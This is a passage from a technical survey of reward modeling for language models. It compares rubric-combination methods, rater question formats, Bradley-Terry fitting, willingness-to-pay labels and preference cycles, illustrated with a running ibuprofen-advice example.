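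difference = base signal + gain imbalance + residual

The base signal depends on how many more criteria the better response meets. The imbalance is positive if the better response meets the criteria with large gains, and negative if the worse one does. The residual is the judge's remaining error. The raw scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance was positive and 86.4% when it was negative. Dividing by the gains removes the imbalance but magnifies the errors on criteria with small gains.

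They therefore limit extreme scores instead. Their method splits all the scores for a prompt into a low cluster and a high one, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside the range between the medians to the nearer one. This clipping raised the share of perfectly ranked groups from 75.3% to 77.2%. Replacing the judge, Mistral-7B, with a better one, Qwen3.6-27B, helped more, raising the share to 84.9% without clipping. Clipping made a larger difference in training, however. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on a writing test before training, 45.8 after training on the raw scores and 52.2 after training on the clipped scores.

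Fan and colleagues also found that the dataset's official importance weights often ranked responses no better than equal weights, and sometimes worse. But they defined the correct ranking by how many criteria each response meets, so their experiments test how well a rule recovers that count, which favours equal weights. A response that meets three trivial criteria and fails a vital one would rank above one that meets only the vital criterion.

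Overlapping criteria distort the weights in another way. If a rubric asks separately whether an answer is clear, readable and easy to follow, one quality earns credit three times. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, correct for this by comparing every pair of responses on every criterion and recording each response's win rate. A criterion gets more weight if it separates the responses well and less if its win rates resemble those of other criteria, and the method blends these weights with the ones set in advance. The reward then compares two distances:

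*R* = *D*⁻ / (*D*⁺ + *D*⁻)

*D*⁺ is the distance to an ideal response with the best result on every criterion, and *D*⁻ is the distance to a response with the worst result on every criterion.

In the ibuprofen example, A, B and C rank in the same order on relevance and appropriateness, so those criteria overlap, and B loses only on accuracy. If the weights set in advance are equal, the method gives accuracy 46% of the weight and scores A at 0.62, C at 0.59 and B at 0.46. This result is good, but accuracy gained weight because its results differed from those of the other criteria, which is a poor reason. A trivial criterion whose results differed from the rest would have gained weight in the same way.

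Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and reached an average of 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 59.8 when they averaged the same win rates with the same weights. Comparing responses in pairs helped even more, since the distance method reached only 57.9 when the judge scored each response separately. But pairwise judging requires many comparisons, because eight responses form 28 pairs and the judge has to compare each pair on every criterion.

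### CoVal: criteria and weights from the public

In most of these experiments, experts or language models wrote the criteria, but for *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers asked members of the public to write and weight them. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each up to 20 prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant "do this", a negative rating meant "avoid this", and the size showed how much they cared. Participants could also add and rate their own criteria.

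After language models had filtered out unusable entries, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained. The full version of the dataset keeps all of these, an average of 15.4 per prompt. Its score for a response is

score = Σ (mean rating × *n*^¼) / highest achievable total

The sum covers the criteria that the response meets, and *n* is the number of people who rated each one. Having 16 times as many raters only doubles a criterion's weight, so a criterion that 16 people rated 8 on average adds 16 before the division, while one that a single person rated 8 adds 8. Participants never saw each other's criteria, so each criterion a participant wrote entered the score with only its author's rating, and nobody else could object to it. The mean also hides disagreement. If half the raters give a criterion 10 and half give it −10, it adds nothing to the score, just like a criterion that nobody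 cares about.

Many of the criteria conflict. For the prompt about basic income, participants on average wanted arguments for and against, so that users could reach their own conclusion, but they also wanted a "clear, one-sided stance". For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid unrequested religious commentary and another was to include Islamic context. No response can meet all of these, so a second version, CoVal-core, merges duplicates and keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. Its score is the fraction of those criteria that a response meets. A perfect score is therefore possible, but the selection favours the views most common among the participants.

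To check the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. They used 140 of the prompts, with three responses to each: the one that the first participants had ranked highest, a rewrite that added points from the criteria, and a rewrite for general helpfulness and clarity. When two responses had different scores, a rater preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This held for new and returning participants, and larger gaps in score predicted preferences better than small ones.

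Agreement with the crowd as a whole was higher. The full version matched 75% of the pairwise orderings in the crowd's average ranking, and the core version matched 76%. Averaging cancels out much of the variation between individuals, so a score can predict the average ranking fairly well but still predict one user's preferences poorly. The two versions agreed with each other on about 90% of pairs. Four equally weighted criteria did as well as fifteen with detailed weights, which fits Winterfeldt and Fischer's view that simple sums are robust.

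The scores agreed with the crowd less often on the first study's responses, matching 61% of its orderings in the full version and 58% in the core version. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the first study's results directly with the second's, because the sets of responses were different. Still, the first study's responses varied more in score, which should have made them easier to order. Both rewrites in the second study aimed to improve the same response, so part of the agreement there may come from general improvements that both raised the score and pleased raters.

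Unlike a single preference score, a combined score lets a developer see which criteria earned the points. When asked to help a parent talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, GPT-5-Thinking met all four core criteria. GPT-5-Chat met two, missing the ones about expressing unconditional love and providing a short script. Someone who thinks the criterion about unconditional love imposes a particular culture's norms can delete it and check whether the ranking changes. Hitzig and colleagues recommend the scores mainly for this kind of diagnosis, and warn that training on them could reward long, checklist-style responses that meet the criteria only superficially.

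## Collecting judgments and fitting a scale

Every rule for combining criteria needs judgments, and the question a developer asks to collect them limits what the score can mean. Developers and researchers ask five main kinds of question.

| Method | A question about the ibuprofen answers | What the reply reveals | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute mark | How good is A, from 1 to 10? | A level on the rater's own scale | Raters use the scale differently, and marks bunch together |
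| Pairwise choice | Is A or B better? | The order of two answers | It hides the size of the gap |
| Rubric marking | Does A offer an alternative to ibuprofen? | Which criteria an answer meets | It is slow and misses whatever the rubric leaves out |
| Choice between lotteries | Would you take C for certain, or a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B? | The relative sizes of gaps for one prompt | It is unfamiliar and takes many questions |
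| Willingness to pay | How much would you pay to get A instead of B? | The size of a gap in money | People may not pay what they say |

### Absolute marks and pairwise choices

Absolute marks need only one judgment per response, so ten responses take ten marks, while comparing every pair takes 45 choices. Marks also seem to put responses to different prompts on one scale, but one rater's 7 may be another's 5, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

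LLM judges have trouble giving marks too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges mark each response ten times and found that the marks varied between runs. Responses that had won a comparison nearly always got high marks, often above 8 out of 10, but losing responses got only slightly lower marks, and ties were common. The study attributes this to most responses seeming strong when a judge has nothing to compare them with.

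Raters judge responses differently when they see two side by side. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected marks from 1 to 7 for responses shown in pairs and for the same responses shown singly. The order of the two responses differed between the two sets of marks in 58% of 500 comparisons. The study suggests that raters attend to different qualities in the two settings. Neither set is obviously the right one, since a user normally sees only one response.

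Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same professional translators judge machine translations in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or only chose the better of two. For English to German, agreement between translators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.23 for single translations, 0.36 for side-by-side error marking and 0.24 for simple choices. For Chinese to English, the figures were 0.22, 0.25 and 0.24. Translators therefore agreed hardly more when making simple choices than when marking single translations, although simple choices cost about a third less. Marking errors side by side raised agreement more. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time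 if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared marks with choices by having 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with each expert using both methods on the same works. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from choices (Kendall's *W* of 0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they came from marks (0.697). The experts made 45,900 choices and gave only 3,750 marks, but the advantage remained when the team equalised the number of judgments. The choices did not show how good the paintings were in absolute terms, so the team kept the marks for that purpose.

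### JudgmentBench: rubrics against preferences

Rubric marking could in principle reduce these differences between raters, because it replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubric marking with 51 practising lawyers on 30 legal tasks, such as rewriting a contract clause to favour the client. The tasks and rubrics came from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers.

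To test the two methods, the team needed a quality ranking that didn't depend on either. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" responses to each task, telling it to show more or less of six traits, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either marked all three responses against the rubric or compared them in pairs and chose the better one each time.

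| | Pairwise choices | Rubric marks |
|---|---|---|
| How often the response from the higher level came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Choices have a moderate advantage in the first row and a much larger one in the second, because pooling judgments magnifies a small advantage. About 17 lawyers judged each task by each method. The majority of 17 independent judges is right about 93% of the time if each judge is right 67% of the time, but only about 64% of the time if each is right 54% of the time.

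Too few of the rubrics' criteria separated the three levels. When Yang and colleagues compared responses from different levels criterion by criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. The rubrics existed before the experiment and were not designed to measure the six qualities that the team varied. A rubric about those qualities might have separated the levels better.

Length accounts for much of the advantage of choices over the rubric. The "excellent" responses tended to be longer, so the team ran 300 more comparisons in which they regenerated the weaker response to reverse which one was longer. Guessing would favor the better response 50% of the time, and they estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' preference above that level was associated with length. If that share applied to all the comparisons, removing it would leave choices at about 56%, close to the rubric's 54%.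 Some of that 66% may not be bias, because a careful legal answer covers more exceptions and length may therefore be a legitimate part of quality.

The time saved also depends on the number of responses. With three responses, each method takes three judgments. At the median times, comparing every pair becomes slower than rubric marking once there are six responses, although a developer can leave some pairs out. A lawyer using a rubric can also tell the developer which clause of a contract is wrong, information that a preference between two contracts doesn't include.

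### Choices between lotteries

Pairwise choices between responses reveal only their order, but choices between lotteries over responses can also reveal the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms give conditions under which this works. Here *L*, *M* and *N* are lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every response to a prompt.

- Completeness and transitivity: these are the same conditions as for an ordinal utility function, applied to lotteries.
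- Continuity: if she prefers *L* to *M* and *M* to *N*, there is some mixture of *L* and *N* that she finds exactly as good as *M*.
- Independence: if she prefers *L* to *M*, she also prefers a lottery that gives *L* with probability *p* and *N* otherwise to one that gives *M* with probability *p* and *N* otherwise, for any *N* and any *p* above zero.

If her preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function *u* such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ *p*(*y*)*u*(*y*). The function is cardinal, so the only functions that represent her preferences in this way are those of the form *au* + *b* with *a* positive.

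The theorem also gives a procedure for measuring utility. We set the best answer at 1 and the worst at 0, then find the gamble between them that a person likes exactly as much as getting a middle answer for certain. The probability of the best answer in that gamble is the middle answer's utility. In the earlier calculation, A was worth 4 to the woman with high blood pressure, C was worth 0 and B was worth −5. She should be indifferent between C and a gamble that gives A with probability 5/9 and B with probability 4/9, because the gamble is worth (5/9) × 4 − (4/9) × 5 = 0. So *u*(C) is 5/9, or about 0.56.

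Placing each middle answer takes several questions, and the rater has to weigh probabilities as well as texts. People's choices can also violate the axioms. Refusing any chance of B, however small, would violate continuity, and experiments such as those on the Allais paradox have found violations of independence. Raters' choices among plain responses sometimes violate transitivity.

### The Bradley-Terry fit

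Most developers skip gambles and infer the size of a gap from how much raters disagree. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out the assumptions. Each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a fixed score *r*(*x*, *y*). Each rater perceives that score plus a personal error and picks the response that seems better. The difference between a rater's errors on two responses follows the standard logistic distribution, so the chance that it is below *t* is

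σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

A rater picks B over A when the difference in errors is too small to cancel B's lead, which gives the Bradley-Terry model:

P(B over A) = σ(*r*_B − *r*_A)

Suppose 100 raters who know little about drug interactions compare the ibuprofen answers, and 80 choose B. Writing *d* for *r*_B − *r*_A, the likelihood, meaning the probability of these choices given *d*, is

σ(*d*)^80 × (1 − σ(*d*))^20

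The best *d* makes this as large as possible. Its logarithm is 80 log σ(*d*) + 20 log(1 − σ(*d*)), and the slope of the logarithm is 80 − 100σ(*d*). The slope is zero when σ(*d*) = 0.8, so

*d* = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

B, the dangerous answer, ends up 1.39 ahead. The fit converts the raters' opinions into a number and can't correct them.

A reward model computes *r* with a neural network and does the same for many prompts at once. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual loss, which training tries to make small, as

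loss = −average of log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l))

where *y*_w is the response that won the comparison and *y*_l the one that lost. For the 100 raters, the loss is 0.69 if the gap is 0, 0.50 if it is 1.39, and 0.65 if it is 3. Too large a gap costs almost as much as none, because the 20 raters who chose A become very surprising.

The gaps depend on the assumed shape of the errors. Under Bradley-Terry, a 99% majority gives a gap of ln 99 ≈ 4.60, which is 3.3 times the gap for an 80% majority. If the difference between the errors follows a normal distribution instead, as in a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, the gaps are 2.33 and 0.84, a ratio of 2.8. Both models fit either majority perfectly, so we can't tell from one pair of responses which ratio is right. If all 100 raters chose B, no finite gap would fit best under either model.

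Datasets rarely have 100 raters per pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward models with Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models. It had ranked 130 models from 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. A typical reward-model dataset compares each response with only one other, once. A single choice can't show that 80% of raters prefer a response, so the network has to estimate that share from choices about similar texts. Sun and colleagues prove that, under suitable smoothness conditions, the estimated gaps approach the true ones as the data grow, but the proof assumes the Bradley-Terry model is true.

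### What the comparisons leave undetermined

The loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt. If we replace *r* with

*r*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) + *f*(*x*)

then *f*(*x*) cancels in every difference, whatever function of the prompt it is. Rafailov and colleagues call two such reward functions equivalent, because they predict the same choices. This is why raw scores for different prompts aren't comparable. Developers often fix the constants by convention, for instance by making the average score for each prompt zero, but a convention adds no information about which user got the better answer.

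Comparisons across prompts would link the scales. A rater might see an answer about ibuprofen and a sonnet, each with its prompt, and say which response is better. Sun and colleagues find nothing in the theory that requires both responses to share a prompt. They also show that, under fairly general assumptions, mixing prompts widens the average gap between the responses' scores and makes the choices easier. In their example with normally distributed scores, raters label about 67% of pairs correctly at one level of spread and 84% when the variance is ten times as large. But this assumes that a common scale already exists and that raters can perceive it. A rater may be able to tell that the sonnet is the more skilful response without knowing which user gained more.

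Absolute labels are another way to fix the level. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" to some of the preference data. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every point on a rating scale, and training moves the probability towards the part of the scale that matches the label. Zhao and colleagues did something similar for paintings, using works whose marks the experts agreed on as fixed points and fitting the scores around them from pairwise choices. Two fitting methods then disagreed by an average of 0.157 points on a 1-to-5 scale, compared with 0.282 without the fixed points. Labels help to compare responses to different prompts only if "good" means the same for each prompt, but a "good" sonnet and a "good" warning about kidney damage may be worth very different amounts.

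### If the Bradley-Terry model is false

Predictions from any set of scores can be wrong. If Y beats X 80% of the time and Z beats Y 80% of the time, the score gaps add up to 2 ln 4, and the model predicts that Z beats X 94% of the time. If Z actually beats X only 80% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce all three percentages.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the loss in such cases finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones. They measure closeness by average Kullback-Leibler divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

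The fitted scores are a compromise that depends on how often the developer chose to compare each pair. If the three pairs appear equally often, the best fit predicts 73% for Y over X and for Z over Y, and 87% for Z over X. If the pair X and Z appears ten times as often as each of the others, the predictions become 68%, 68% and 81%. The gap in score between X and Y falls from 0.97 to 0.73, although nobody's opinion of either text has changed.

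More data doesn't remove this error. Pukdee and colleagues ran simulations with known choice probabilities. With 131,072 comparisons, the predictions were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed the Bradley-Terry model and 6.6 points when they didn't. In both cases, the scores approached the values the theory predicts.

They also give a condition under which the model is safe. It holds if the winning and losing responses in the dataset are independent of each other once we know the prompt. The right score is then

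*r*(*x*, *y*) = log(*p*₊(*y* | *x*) / *p*₋(*y* | *x*))

where *p*₊ is the probability of drawing the response as a winner and *p*₋ the probability of drawing it as a loser. A text that is four times as likely to appear among the winners scores ln 4. Making one response by editing the other can break the condition, since the two are then closely related. Rosset and colleagues' truthfulness pairs, in which a language model corrupted the facts in a good answer, were made in much this way, and developers who build such pairs have some reason to distrust the fitted gaps.

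### Why comparisons within prompts can pick the wrong model

Even if the Bradley-Terry model predicts choices perfectly, the gaps between its scores may not measure how much the differences between responses matter. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two pairs of responses. The first pair is identical except for an obvious spelling error in one response, while the second pairs accurate health information with dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both cases, so Bradley-Terry assigns the two improvements about the same gap. The size of the majority shows how easily people can tell the responses apart, but it doesn't measure how much the difference affects the user.

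This is a problem because training involves trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples while they trained a model on preferences. The average loss fell, but by the end of training the loss had risen on 27% of the examples. Someone has to decide which prompts may get worse, and the data provide no basis for that decision.

Their main theorem is that if the data record only which of two responses to the same prompt is better, no algorithm can pick the developer's favourite model for every possible set of models and every preference that satisfies the axioms.

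The proof uses two models and two prompts. Suppose Model 1 gives the better answer about ibuprofen, Model 2 writes the better letter of complaint, and they otherwise behave identically. A health service values the improvement in the ibuprofen answer at 100 and the improvement in the letter at 1, so it prefers Model 1. A letter-writing service values them at 1 and 2, so it prefers Model 2. Both services agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they produce the same dataset. An algorithm given that dataset and these two models must return the same model to both services, so one service gets the model it values less.

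A second theorem shows what information would be enough. A language model gives a lottery over responses for each prompt, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can apply to preferences between whole models. Whitfill and Slocum show that a developer's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when some function *r* represents them through the total

*U*(π) = Σ*ₓ* Σ*ᵧ* π(*y* | *x*) *r*(*x*, *y*)

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that model π gives response *y* to prompt *x*. The function is unique up to

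*r*′(*x*, *y*) = *a* *r*(*x*, *y*) + *b*(*x*)

with *a* positive. The constant *b*(*x*) may differ between prompts because it adds the same amount to every model's total. The problem with incomparable raw scores is therefore harmless when a developer chooses between models on a fixed set of prompts. But the unit *a* has to be the same for all prompts. Multiplying the ibuprofen scores by 100 and leaving the letters alone can change which model is best, and comparisons within prompts leave this factor open. Gambles on responses to a single prompt leave it open too, because they give each prompt a scale with its own unit.

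The theorem does not show that developers need numbers from raters. The missing information is about trade-offs between prompts, and a rater could supply it without a number by saying that fixing the ibuprofen answer mattered more than polishing the letter. That comparison would be enough to distinguish the two services. The theorem also does not show how often ordinary preference data lead to a bad choice, since it rules out only an algorithm that always succeeds.

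Sun and colleagues argue that a developer could replace Bradley-Terry with an ordinary classifier, because a reward model used to find the best response only needs to rank responses correctly. This is true when choosing among responses to one prompt, but it can fail when training a model on its average score. The average combines score gaps from different prompts, so two scoring methods that rank each prompt's responses identically can still give different models the highest average.

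### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum measured the gaps in quality between responses on a common scale by asking people to value them in money. They took prompts and pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and from a public dataset released by Anthropic. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, chose the better response and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. For some items, they valued the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The labellers reported that choosing and valuing took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing. The team collected more than 25,000 judgments.

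The published examples look sensible. One labeller valued a proper list of data structures 6.34 higher than a response containing only a spreadsheet error message. Another valuation was 0.13 for a slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family".

Instead of the Bradley-Terry loss, the fit minimises the sum of

(*r*(*x*, *y*′) − *r*(*x*, *y*) − *w*)²

where *w* is the payment for getting *y*′ instead of *y*. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with payments for every pair of responses to every prompt, maximising the fitted score picks the developer's favourite model, provided the payments are accurate.

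Their experiments compared this loss with the ordinary one in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO trains the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model. A response's implicit score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. Whitfill and Slocum call the version that uses payments CDPO.

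In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which whole model they preferred. Each method used the labellers' judgments of the individual responses to favour one model. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right in 92% and DPO in 33%. (These add up to more than 100% because either model counted as right when the labeller had no preference.) This is the most direct evidence that payments carry information about trade-offs. However, labellers supplied both the payments and the overall preferences, so the result shows that the two kinds of judgment are consistent, but not that either tracks benefit to users. The team had also piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which may make the difference look larger than it is.

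CDPO's implicit scores also predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than DPO's. A model trained on payments ought to predict them better, so this mainly shows that the payments aren't pure noise. Whitfill and Slocum also cite as evidence against Bradley-Terry that the payments don't follow a logistic distribution. This evidence is weaker, because Bradley-Terry assumes logistic errors around the gap for each pair but assumes nothing about how the gaps vary from pair to pair.

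In a simulation that treated an existing reward model's scores as the truth, training on the exact gaps between scores gave a 50% higher average reward than training on the choices alone. In the last experiment, the team trained Mistral-7B on the real payments.

| Measure | DPO (choices) | CDPO (payments) |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
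| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Consistent with the theory, CDPO got about as many pairs right as DPO, but it did better on the ones that mattered more and worse on style. But guessing would score about 50% on the first row, so neither model had learned much about the raters' choices. The results also depend heavily on β, a setting that controls how far training may move the model from the original. The table uses β = 0.1. With β = 0.01, CDPO scored 65% on the first row and DPO scored 50%. With β = 0.25, both scored 34%, well below chance.

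### How far to trust the payments

Labellers in the study stated payments but didn't make them. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, call the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay "hypothetical bias". Across many economic valuation studies, respondents overstate their payments by about a factor of two. Doubling every payment would do no harm, because the scale's unit is arbitrary, but exaggerating some improvements more than others would distort the scale. For example, a labeller might name an unrealistically large sum for correct medical advice because it seems the responsible thing to say, but a realistic one for a better poem.

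Asking people directly what they would pay seems at least to be a reasonable method. The Marketing Center's *Quick but not dirty*, a summary of Schmidt and Bijmolt's 115 results, reports that indirect methods overestimate real payments by 10 percentage points more than direct methods do. Those results concern consumer goods, which people are used to buying, whereas few people have bought a single improved paragraph.

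The method also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone at every level of wealth. A rich labeller might offer $10 for an improvement, while a poor labeller who values it more can offer only $1. Whitfill and Slocum therefore suggest dividing each labeller's payments by the standard deviation of those payments. This removes the effect of wealth, but also removes real differences in value. If one labeller saw mostly medical errors and another saw mostly spelling errors, dividing would make their typical payments look alike.

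Five labellers are too few to show whether a larger group would give similar payments. Each training example had only one labeller, and in a small separate check the labellers' judgments matched about 67% of the time. Each labeller was also guessing on behalf of someone else, because the study's target is the developer's preferences, yet the instructions were to give the most that "you" would be happy to spend. A labeller who doesn't take blood-pressure tablets has little personal reason to pay for the right answer about ibuprofen. A labeller who believes the wrong answer would pay to get it, and a large payment would make that mistake count for more in training than a simple choice would.

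### Inferring strength from other signals

Developers could avoid asking for payments if existing data showed how strong each preference was. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried three signals of strength in *ResponseRank*: how quickly a rater chose, how many raters agreed, and whether the rater called the preference "clear" or "slight". None of these measures strength in known units, and some raters are faster than others. ResponseRank therefore uses only the order of each signal's values within groups where they are comparable, such as choices by the same rater.

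The method ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest and fits the gaps to that ranking. If *s*₁ is the gap for the stronger of two preferences and *s*₂ the gap for the weaker, the probability of the observed ranking is

e^*s*₁ / (e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂ + 1) × e^*s*₂ / (e^*s*₂ + 1)

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison that has a gap of zero and always ranks last, so the fit favours positive gaps. With a single comparison, only the second factor remains and the method is ordinary Bradley-Terry. With two comparisons, gaps of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.49 if the stronger preference has the larger gap and 0.22 if it has the smaller one. Bradley-Terry, fitted to one choice for each pair, would give both cases the same probability.

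Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters judged each pair of responses. Ranking by agreement raised the score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, and matched Bradley-Terry's result with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the raters' stated strengths of preference raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.41). Real response times did poorly, although simulated ones had worked well. The team suspects the real times were misleading because raters also had to fill in categories and reasons for each choice.

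Agreement helped predict preferences, but measuring it takes several raters per pair and doesn't resolve Whitfill and Slocum's objection. Four raters will all quickly reject a response with an obvious spelling error, but they may split over a plausible medical error that only a pharmacist would notice. Ranking by agreement or speed would then give the spelling error the larger gap.

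## When judgments conflict, within one person and between people

If 80 of 100 choices favour one response, a Bradley-Terry fit scores that response 1.39 higher than the other. The fit is the same whether 20 people firmly disagree with the other 80, or everyone wavers and picks the other response one time in five. The difference matters to a developer because a different response would serve the 20 dissenters better, but wouldn't help people who keep changing their minds.

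### Cycles in one person's choices

Suppose a rater marks three responses on three criteria and prefers whichever response wins on at least two of them.

| Response | Relevance | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a rater marks three responses on relevance, coherence and accuracy, and in each pair prefers the one that wins on more criteria. Q beats P on coherence and accuracy, P beats R on relevance and coherence, and R beats Q on relevance and accuracy. She therefore prefers Q to P, P to R and R to Q, and no assignment of a single score to each response can reproduce these preferences. If the three pairs appear equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts each choice with 50% probability, even though she chooses the same way every time. A weighted sum of her marks cannot produce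 a cycle. If she weighted the criteria equally, each response would total 6 and she would be indifferent between them.

Real responses can form such cycles when the deciding criterion changes from one comparison to the next. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) found examples among responses scored separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, and compiled them into four small datasets of 216 to 363 cases. The researchers changed the criterion themselves, so the datasets don't show how often people change criteria.

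Most measurements of cycles concern LLM judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested judges on long answers to questions and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. For comparison, a judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles.

Close calls seem to cause many of these cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo generally produced more cycles when the models it compared were closer in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more cycles than GPT-4-Turbo however close the models were, probably because it could not tell the responses apart and relied on biases. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found fewer cycles in the choices of more capable models (a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models). Some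 models also produce cycles because they strongly favour options in a certain position. Without the six models most affected by this bias, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant.

Cycles between nearly equal responses do little harm, since any of them is almost as good as the best. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a more troublesome cause of cycles. A model may answer from one of several consistent orderings, and the cycle appears only when researchers pool the answers. A judge that picked one of the three criteria at random for each comparison would prefer Q to P, P to R, and R to Q, each two times in three, so repeating the comparisons would confirm the cycle instead of removing it.

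### The same person on another day, or in another format

People also reverse their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The unstable choices were those first marked only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices, which makes the labels more stable but leaves out the close cases.

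If we ignore ties, a simple model shows what 68% implies. Suppose a person has a settled favourite in each pair and picks it with probability *q* each time, independently. She agrees with herself when she picks it twice or misses it twice:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.68

which gives *q* = 0.8. A scorer that knew all her settled favourites would then match only 80% of her individual choices. With 75 comparisons the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, so the 80% is rough. Still, the labellers in Whitfill and Slocum's study agreed with each other about 67% of the time, no less often than these people agreed with themselves. Some of what looks like disagreement between raters may therefore be each rater's own inconsistency.

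Whether people read or hear responses can also change which one they prefer. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) used 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses. One group of people read the responses, and another heard a synthetic voice speak them. About nine people in each group rated each response from 1 to 100. The two groups' average ratings favored the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce.

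Different people judged each format, and many pairs were close, so two groups of readers might also have disagreed on many prompts. Agreement rose when the team counted only pairs with a clear gap. But in a further analysis, the team found that the format shifted preferences by different amounts on different prompts, with no overall shift in one direction. In both formats, people rated longer responses higher, though the effect was weaker in audio, and slightly favoured the response they met second. A developer who fits a score to readers' choices and uses it for a voice assistant therefore risks misjudging what listeners prefer.

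The study also shows that a stable score requires averaging ratings from several people. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of one person's ratings was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. Averaging about nine people's ratings raised it to 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. Most preference datasets have far fewer than nine judgments per response.

### Ties and responses that people cannot compare

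A rater who picks neither response may think they are equally good, or she may find them incomparable, like the painkiller that causes drowsiness and the one that leaves the patient clear-headed. A small improvement to one response would settle the choice if they were equally good, but it might not if they were incomparable.

In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann studied utility theory without the completeness axiom, which says that a person can compare any two options. He showed that if her preferences satisfy the other axioms and suitable continuity conditions, some utility function still gives a higher number to whichever response she prefers. But the function also gives numbers to responses she can't compare, so a higher number doesn't show that she prefers a response.

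One way to avoid inventing a preference is to keep several utility functions and rank one response above another only when all the functions agree. In the running example, answer A beats B if accuracy has more than 28% of the weight. Someone who can only say that accuracy deserves between 20% and 40% of the weight would leave A and B unranked. A range of 40% to 60% is equally wide, but A beats B at every weight in it, so A would rank first.

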